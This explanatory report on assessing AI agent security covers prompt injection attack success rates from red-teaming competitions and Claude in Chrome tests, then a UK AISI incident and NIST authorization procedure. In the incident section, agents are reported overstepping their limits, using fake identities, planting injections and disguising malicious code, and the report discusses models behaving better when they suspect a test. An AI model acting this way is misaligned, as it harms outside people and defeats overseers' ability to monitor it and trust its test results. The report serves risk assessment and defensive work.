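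OpenAI disclosed more, but mostly about biological and chemical risks. According to the system card, its Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the release as having high capability in biology and chemistry, and found the safeguards against that risk sufficient. OpenAI reports no comparable decision for prompt injection. Several unnamed cybersecurity organizations attacked the product during development. OpenAI then accepted a model that had failed a third of the tests in which it had to fetch data before leaking it. That may have been reasonable given the other protections, but outsiders can't tell what score would have delayed the launch.

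OpenAI withheld the details of the attacks and the latest defenses to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. This is a good reason to keep working attacks private, but a weaker one for withholding who accepted the remaining risk, because that information would help an attacker very little.

PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that more developers signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Government testers may therefore see more agents before customers do, but customers will benefit directly only if they can learn the results. Until then, a customer can ask the vendor which version the outside testers examined, whether they attacked the complete product, whether they retested it after the repairs, and which problems remained unfixed at launch. If the vendor won't answer, the customer's approver has no basis for counting the outside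 test as evidence and should restrict the agent's access as though nobody had tested it.

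## What attack success rates show: a red-teaming competition and Claude for Chrome

Vendors that publish prompt injection test results usually report an attack success rate. Anthropic has published rates from zero to about 91% for one model, Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference comes from the attacker, the task and the safeguards in use, so an approver who sees a low rate has to find out how the testers measured it before using it to decide how much access to give the agent.

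### A competition against 13 models

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents for a share of $40,000 in prizes. It analyzed the results with several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, which had found the ChatGPT Agent flaws earlier that year. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against each of the 13 models.

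Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use software tools, for example in shopping or healthcare, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

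In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and an AI model checked the agent's final reply for signs of the attack. Requiring concealment makes sense because many users read only the final reply, but it lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the grader's criteria in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. The 16% matters more for a company whose agent can pay suppliers, because a harmful payment loses money even if the agent reports it.

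The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They made 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, which gives about 3.2% across the models. Dividing by submitted attacks would give about 12.8%.

The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but the website hid the models' names, so participants could not have favored Anthropic's.

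General ability predicts these differences poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Success rates also vary with the type of agent. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it used tools, so a buyer should look for the figure that matches the planned use.

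### How attacks carry over between models

After the competition, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who uses only attacks that succeeded against a weak model will therefore learn little about a strong one.

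Attackers could reuse some attacks on new targets with almost no rewriting. One participant wrote a template telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organizers asked vendors to turn off their filters. Real attackers usually have to guess what the agent is doing, but they may be able to send a series of messages, which the competition didn't allow, and may not care whether the agent reveals the attack afterwards. The rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a company's own agent will fail.

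Newer models are much better at resisting attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026 and set up a bug bounty for production versions of agents. From the rounds in the first half of 2026, it selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and replayed them against others. Anthropic gives the results in its September 1, 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for the most resistant model from another company and 24% to 53% for most of the rest.

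Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in those rounds, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than other models. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means nobody had tailored the attacks to Fable 5.1. An attacker who did might succeed more than 1.0% of the time.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

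| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The same reasoning applies to a test in which no attack succeeds. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance is 5%, since a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without a success are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with up to about 0.3%.

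Demonstrating a very low attack success rate takes many attempts. To show that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds, a tester would need to see about 300,000 independent attempts fail in a row, more than the whole competition collected.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on another Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured figures are lower, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, where repeating them helps little.

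Attackers who adapt can succeed far more often than the formula predicts. An attacker who reads the agent's response and rewrites the text accordingly has a better chance on the next attempt, so p rises as the attack goes on. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) easily got past defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%.

According to Anthropic's September system card, Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts across 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model on the same scenarios. Anthropic doesn't expect real attackers to do this well, because Gray Swan had trained Shade on the scenarios used in the test. Still, the result shows that a success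 rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. For the same reason, the 3/n bound covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried.

An attacker can also reuse a successful attack. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the models they had first broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Suppose an attacker needs 100 attempts to find one email that hijacks an agent, then sends it to 1,000 companies that use the same agent. From a 1% success rate, you would expect about ten victims, but if the email works half the time, there will be about 500. The companies' risks are linked because they all depend on the same model.

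### Claude for Chrome, from pilot to general release

Anthropic's browser extension, first called Claude for Chrome and now Claude in Chrome, reads web pages, clicks links and fills in forms using the accounts the user is logged in to. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced it in August 2025 for 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan. Anthropic had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, Claude read an email with instructions to delete messages for security reasons, and deleted the user's emails without asking.

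Both rates are for an experimental autonomous mode that users had to turn on. Outside that mode, Claude asked users before taking high-risk actions such as buying something or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked financial websites and advised pilot users to avoid sites with legal or medical information. It said it wanted the rates much closer to zero before a wider release.

The safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0% on four types of attack specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see. Anthropic didn't give the number of attempts for this set. If there were 30, for example, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

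In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and published results from a harder test. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5, it succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the pilot, and 1.4% with improved ones. The pilot's safeguards had halved the rate in August but made little difference against this attacker. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

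Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the release to every paid plan in August 2026. By then, Anthropic had retired one of its earlier tests because none of its attacks succeeded against the current models, and had moved to stronger attacks from professional testers. These attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. A customer who had approved the extension because of the 1.4% figure would have learned nine months later that stronger attacks could succeed about 12 times as often.

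| Published | Model | Test | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not stated | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger professional attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |
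| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

Both the attacks and the safeguards changed between rows, so the rows don't form a single series. In the September test, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.27%. But the ten attempts in each scenario are similar, so it may be fairer to count the 110 scenarios, which gives a bound of about 2.7%.

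Even that bound covers only existing attacks, which the testers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied to the newer ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another model, which Anthropic released in November. If the agent now uses that model, an approval that relied on the September figures is due for review.

While the attack success rates fell, Anthropic gave the extension more freedom. In the version of the side panel that most plans now use, Claude by default approves actions it considers safe, although users can switch back to approving each one themselves. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude can now open financial sites if the user gives permission. An attack in 2026 may therefore be less likely to succeed than one in the pilot, but could do more damage if it did.

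### The same model with different safeguards

The July figures for Opus 4.8 show how much safeguards can change a result. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which includes the older model for comparison, reports that attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 browser scenarios with the safeguards off, and in one with them on. With the safeguards on, which Anthropic calls auto mode, probes scan the text that reaches the model for likely injections, and a classifier checks each action before Claude carries it out.

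The benefit of safeguards also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that they cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%, a much smaller improvement than in the browser. A buyer who read only the coding result for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, would have missed its vulnerability when operating a graphical interface. No attack worked in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but in a graphical interface, VentureBeat puts the chance of a breach within 200 attempts at 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

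Attacks can fail on most attempts even when every scenario has a weakness. Anthropic's probes cut the stronger Shade attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The second result is more relevant when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

A safeguard against one danger can increase another. When Anthropic's filters detect a risky cybersecurity or biology request, they can pass it to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. In the July coding test of Opus 5, which didn't include these handovers, the original Shade attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. In the September test, which did include them, the rate was 2.68%, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. The handovers probably explain most of the increase. An approver who asks only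 which model the agent uses would not find out about them.

Several settings determine whether the published rates apply to a deployment of Claude in Chrome. Anthropic ran its 2026 browser tests in Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, but on Enterprise plans the extension's side panel doesn't run in Cowork until an administrator enables it. The assessor should record which version of the panel employees have, whether it approves actions automatically, and which websites the administrator allows.

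### Whether a low rate can justify release

People who accept a low attack success rate as grounds for release can point out that companies already tolerate imperfect defenses. Employees sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, but companies still let them use email. An agent without access to a user's accounts is also much less useful. Anthropic built the extension partly for internal dashboards and older systems that have no other connection to Claude, and strictly limiting access to logged-in sites would rule out many of them.

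Test conditions can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's adaptive attackers practice on the test scenarios and get up to 200 attempts at each one, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". An attacker choosing a target may skip a product that resists nearly every known attack.

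Critics argue that an average rate is the wrong measure when an attacker can choose what to send. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called the pilot's 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Current rates are far lower, but his objection applies to any rate above zero if one successful attack could be disastrous. The Decoder contrasts Anthropic's zero attack success rate in the browser test with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

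Some attacks worked across many models, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude from this that training alone won't be enough. They call for systems that restrict what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from determining its actions. IMDA also prefers such limits because they hold whatever text the model receives.

Anthropic answers that its two layers act at different points, so an attack has to defeat both. Having two layers helps most when the harmful action looks out of place. In the competition's email scenario, the harmful action was to mark one message as read while sorting an inbox, very close to what the user had asked for. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request could easily let it through. Permissions might not help either, because an agent that sorts email may need to mark messages as read.

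Permissions can also be broader than anyone intended, as they were at PocketOS, but an assessor can test them directly by sending a forbidden request. No comparable test exists for a model's resistance to injections that nobody has written yet. Some models also recognize when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret.

A low success rate can justify release when the organization could tolerate the worst action the agent's permissions allow. Suppose an agent reads ten malicious emails a month. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would follow an attacker's instructions about once every eight years, and at 1%, about once every ten months. If an attacker finds wording that works half the time, it would follow them about five times a month. A company could put up with five misleading summaries a month until someone noticed, but not with five payments to an attacker. If the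 agent can make payments, the company needs a control that still works after an injection succeeds, such as a second person's approval in the bank's own system.

Anthropic released Claude for Chrome to all paying customers based on its test results, but warns them that the risk "is not zero" and strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts or work accounts with sensitive company data. It also recommends a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to sensitive accounts. A company that uses such a profile can benefit from the low attack success rate on ordinary websites without relying on it to protect the company's bank account.

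## The UK AI Security Institute's test incident of July 2026

A security test can do harm if the agent being tested can reach real systems. On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its evaluations had been acting against real people and organizations, in some cases for days. AISI published an account of the incident and later replayed part of it in a simulation. The replay gives some evidence of how well tests predict an agent's behavior in live use.

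### What the agents did

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Each agent had to break into a range and find a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also turned off the providers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the models' full capabilities.

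Across 10 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

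Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It planted prompt injections where other AI systems might read them. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are rough because agents that reuse one another's accounts are not independent.

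AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed.

### The state of each control

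| Control | State during the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from AISI's internal systems | Enabled | Held, but no agent tried to break out |
| Limits on internet access | Absent by choice | Agents reached real people and projects |
| Providers' cyber classifiers | Off by choice | No filter blocked the attacks |
| Monitoring | General network monitoring | Raised an alert after the attacks had begun |
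| Instructions about the internet | No explicit prohibitions | Agents used deception to pursue the task |
| Human review outside AISI | Outside AISI's control | A maintainer refused the malicious code |

No agent attacked the isolation barrier, so we know only that it was in place. AISI would need a separate test to find out how well it resists an attack.

AISI had limits on internet access available but had not enabled them. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, but for this one it relied on general monitoring of the institute's network, which had no rules about what the agents should be doing. The alert came only because one agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

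The maintainer's refusal stopped the worst attempt, but AISI could not have counted on it. The institute acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

Some runs also had a misconfigured task description, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, but this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. A tester should still check that each task has a permitted solution. Otherwise, the result may show how an agent behaves when the task is impossible, which could differ from its usual behavior.

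### A risk judgment that had gone out of date

AISI had weighed the risk of open internet access for earlier generations of models and found it acceptable. It now says, "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The earlier decision may well have been sound, because a model that can't sustain a long deception can do less harm with internet access than one that can create and maintain several fake identities.

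A reassessment trigger would have required AISI to review the decision before giving a more capable model the same access. Companies can easily miss this kind of lapse because the risk can grow without anyone changing a setting.

There is a good argument for keeping some internet access in tests. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, argues that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat. Without internet access, a model might fail a task that it could complete with tools from the web, and the tester would underestimate its abilities. Lahav and others propose controlled access, which AISI did not have in July. Testers could let agents download tools from a list of approved sites but block them from creating accounts or sending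 messages.

A tester who chooses isolation has to check that it works. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had left it connected. A simple check before starting the agent is to try to reach an outside address from the test machine by every route the agent could use. Even working restrictions can fail under attack. In the same month as AISI's incident, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products.

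AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and revised how it designs them. It could then resume most of its evaluation work. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, which cyber tests previously had by default.

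### Authorizing a test and rehearsing its shutdown

On November 12, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organizations that test the cyber abilities of AI models and agents. It concentrates on tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which the tester has reduced the model's safeguards. The directorate advises testers to:

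- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly;
- test emergency shutdown procedures, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test;
- fix weaknesses and apply the lessons of earlier incidents to later tests.

The directorate also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to control the risk.

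The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorize such tests and manage their risks, such as chief information security officers. A risky test therefore needs its own approver, before anyone decides whether to deploy the agent. The engineers who run the test are poorly placed to accept that risk for the organization, especially if an agent could contact people outside it.

AISI's response suggests that a shutdown rehearsal should also measure how long detection takes. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, which is fairly quick. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on Saturday, July 25, and the alert came on Tuesday morning, so most of the exposure came before anyone knew about it. A rehearsal that starts when a manager announces an emergency would leave out detection, the slowest part of the response.

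The tester can make the rehearsal more realistic by having a harmless program make forbidden requests, such as to an unapproved address that the tester owns, without telling the people on duty. The tester then records when the alert appears, when someone acts on it and when the last request arrives. At least one rehearsal should take place at night or on a weekend. Afterwards, the tester tries the agent's credentials to confirm that they no longer work, and looks for scheduled jobs or other programs that could restart the agent.

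Stopping the agent also doesn't remove what it has already sent or published. In AISI's evaluation, accounts and instructions from one run were still available to agents in later runs. A shutdown plan should therefore list the outside services the agent can reach and a contact at each.

Most companies won't ask an agent to hack a network, but their tests can cause smaller versions of the same problem. If an assessor plants a malicious email and the agent obeys it, the agent's reply could go to a real customer. The test system should deliver all outgoing mail to a mailbox the assessor controls.

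### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked real people because it thought they were part of the exercise. During the incident it had called them "personas". The researchers took the record of the run up to the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued in a simulation with no internet access.

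With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack, meaning it prepared or attempted one, in all 25 runs. When the researchers separately asked the model about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Asking the model therefore could not replace observing its behavior, as with the browser agents that could recognize an injection and still follow it.

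The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, but it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Clear prohibitions might have prevented much of what happened in July, but not reliably. With so few runs, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A prohibition might also work better in the user's original request than in a summary.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, although human developers who use AI assistants commonly have such files. All the reasons the researchers judged invalid favored continuing the attack. Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, because it makes the action sound permitted. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed one of the company's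 incidents for this reason. A rule that flags the action itself, such as creating an account on an outside website, doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

### Whether tests predict live behavior

The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
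|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack where an attack looks easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is more reassuring if it would reason the same way in live use.

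Mythos 5 had a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol both in the simulation and on the real internet in July. This is some evidence that simulated tests can rank models correctly, but it compares only two models, in cybersecurity challenges with the usual filters off. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an office agent would attack someone.

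A model's suspicions can distort a test in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more readily than in live use, so the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. A model that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether better training or greater suspicion explained the improvement.

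In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Testers therefore had very few cases in which to observe the model when it wasn't considering that possibility. The figure alone doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or that it changed its behavior.

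Evidence on how much suspicion changes behavior is still thin. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but offered little estimate of the direction or size of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect in one task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and cheating on one task may not predict other misconduct, but approvers should still take a nearly fivefold drop into account.

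Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this, because Mythos 5 applied the same excuse to real people. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects a test. This applies to the low rate at which Mythos 5.2 used stray credentials in Anthropic's sandbox.

Tests of permissions avoid the problem, because they don't involve the model. For behavior that permissions can't limit, an organization can make its tests resemble ordinary work, with realistic files, names and requests. It can also give the live agent narrow access at first, and compare the agent's logged actions with the test results before expanding that access.

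## How US federal officials authorize a system to operate

Neither Perplexity nor OpenAI disclosed who judged its agent secure enough to release, or what result would have stopped the launch. US federal agencies make this kind of decision through a formal procedure, NIST's Risk Management Framework. Before an agency runs a computer system, a senior official has to review evidence about its security and sign an authorization. NIST designed the framework to apply to any type of information system without modification, so it covers AI agents. However, NIST has not yet published controls written for them.

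### From selected controls to a signed decision

NIST's Special Publication 800-37 divides the process into seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to read emailed public-records requests and assign each one to an office in a tracking system. The agent doesn't need to open the records or reply to anyone.

After naming the people responsible, the agency categorizes the system by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause. The requests contain names and home addresses, so the agency might rate the system as moderate impact, the middle of three levels. The rating determines a starting set of controls, called a baseline, from NIST's catalog, Special Publication 800-53. The agency adjusts the baseline to suit the system and puts the controls in place.

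An assessor then writes a plan of what to check and how. The authorizing official, the approver in this process, reviews the plan before the work starts, which makes it harder for anyone to drop an awkward test later. For systems of moderate or high impact, the assessor must be independent of the people who build and run the system. In the report, the assessor marks each part of a control "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The agency fixes what it can, the assessor checks the fixes, and the agency lists the remaining findings in a plan with deadlines.

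| Document | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan | System owner | The selected controls and how the agency implements them |
| Assessment plan | Assessor | What the assessor will check, and by which methods |
| Assessment report | Assessor | The result for each control, with the evidence |
| Plan of action and milestones | System owner | Unrepaired findings, with resources and deadlines |
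| Authorization decision | Authorizing official | The decision, its conditions, its end date or review schedule, and events that reopen it |

The authorizing official can grant an authorization to operate, usually with conditions. For the records agent, one condition might be that a clerk confirms every assignment for the first three months. The official can also deny authorization, which means a new system can't start operating and a running one must stop. If another organization has already authorized a system, such as a cloud service, the official can review the existing evidence and grant an authorization to use that system. A separate kind of authorization covers controls that many systems share, such as an agency-wide login service.

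The authorizing official accepts the residual risk on the agency's behalf by signing the authorization. Staff can prepare the documents and recommend a decision, but only the official can accept the risk, and the official can't be a contractor. A vendor's certificate may inform the decision, but the official remains responsible for it.

Private companies can be in the same position. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, running alongside the real process without affecting it. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, would have been liable for the missed matches.

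### Three ways to assess one control

NIST's Special Publication 800-53A gives assessors three methods. They can examine documents, settings or activities; interview the people involved; and test a control by operating it under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

All three methods apply to control AC-6 (least privilege), which limits users and the programs acting for them to the access their tasks require. Under this control, the records agent may only read the requests inbox and fill in one field of the tracking system.

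The assessor first compares the agent's tasks with its account permissions, exported from the email and tracking systems. The export might show that the account can edit every field of a request, including the legal deadline, because the tracking system offers only a general "editor" role. The assessor can record that finding without running the agent.

In an interview, the assessor asks the administrator why the agent has each permission, who can add more, and whether the agent ever uses another account. The administrator might mention that a developer lent the agent a personal login during a trial and never took it back. The exported permissions wouldn't show this, because they describe a different account.

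The assessor then signs in to a test copy with each credential the agent can use, and tries to read a request, assign it to an office, change its deadline, delete it, and open a personnel file. The system should accept the first two actions and refuse the others. If it accepts the deletion, AC-6 is not operating, regardless of what is written in the security plan or what the administrator has said. The assessor should try each action both on the website and through the API, because Railway's protection against deletion covered only its website.

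The assessment plan also sets how deep each method goes and how much of the system it covers. Assessors don't have to use every method on every control, so "satisfied" can mean that someone only read a policy. An authorizing official therefore needs to know which method produced each result, and should insist on a test for the controls that limit an agent's worst actions.

### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

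AC-6 applies to agents, but the assessor had to work out what it means for one. NIST plans to help with overlays, which are sets of controls customized for a particular technology. An overlay can select controls from the catalog, change their wording and add guidance. In August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for its AI overlays, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project became COSIS on October 20, 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

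NIST has proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. In a January outline, NIST (2026) put agents in the last of five volumes. It planned to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June and the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. The October version of the project page lists no draft for agents and still offers only the January outline for download, so the agent volume may well be late.

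The outline does contain a sample entry for AC-6, written for predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when machines will need repair. According to the entry, AC-6 is already in the moderate baseline and applies throughout the system's life. Under it, the organization defines the minimum access rights of "users, services, models, and pipelines" (pipelines are automated sequences of processing steps). An agent overlay would presumably extend this to tools and to the other agents that an agent can call.

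NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* covers single agents separately from systems in which several agents coordinate their actions. The ServiceNow attack shows why this distinction is useful. An assessor who checked only the ticket-reading agent could have found its tools acceptable and missed that it could enlist another agent with more powerful tools.

The overlays will be optional, and the outline assumes that an organization already has the moderate baseline controls in place. An organization without them would have to implement them first. Others don't need to wait for NIST, because an assessor can write down what a control requires of an agent before testing it, as in the AC-6 example.

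### FedRAMP 20x and recurring evidence

In Rev5, FedRAMP's older process for certifying cloud services, providers describe their controls largely in prose. The newer process, 20x, measures results through Key Security Indicators (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, 2026). FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

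Several indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) concern how a provider changes its systems. One is that, wherever reasonable, the provider redeploys a version-controlled copy rather than editing the live system. Another is that the provider persistently reviews whether its change procedures work. FedRAMP lists the related SP 800-53 controls beside each indicator, so an agency can connect the evidence to its own security plan.

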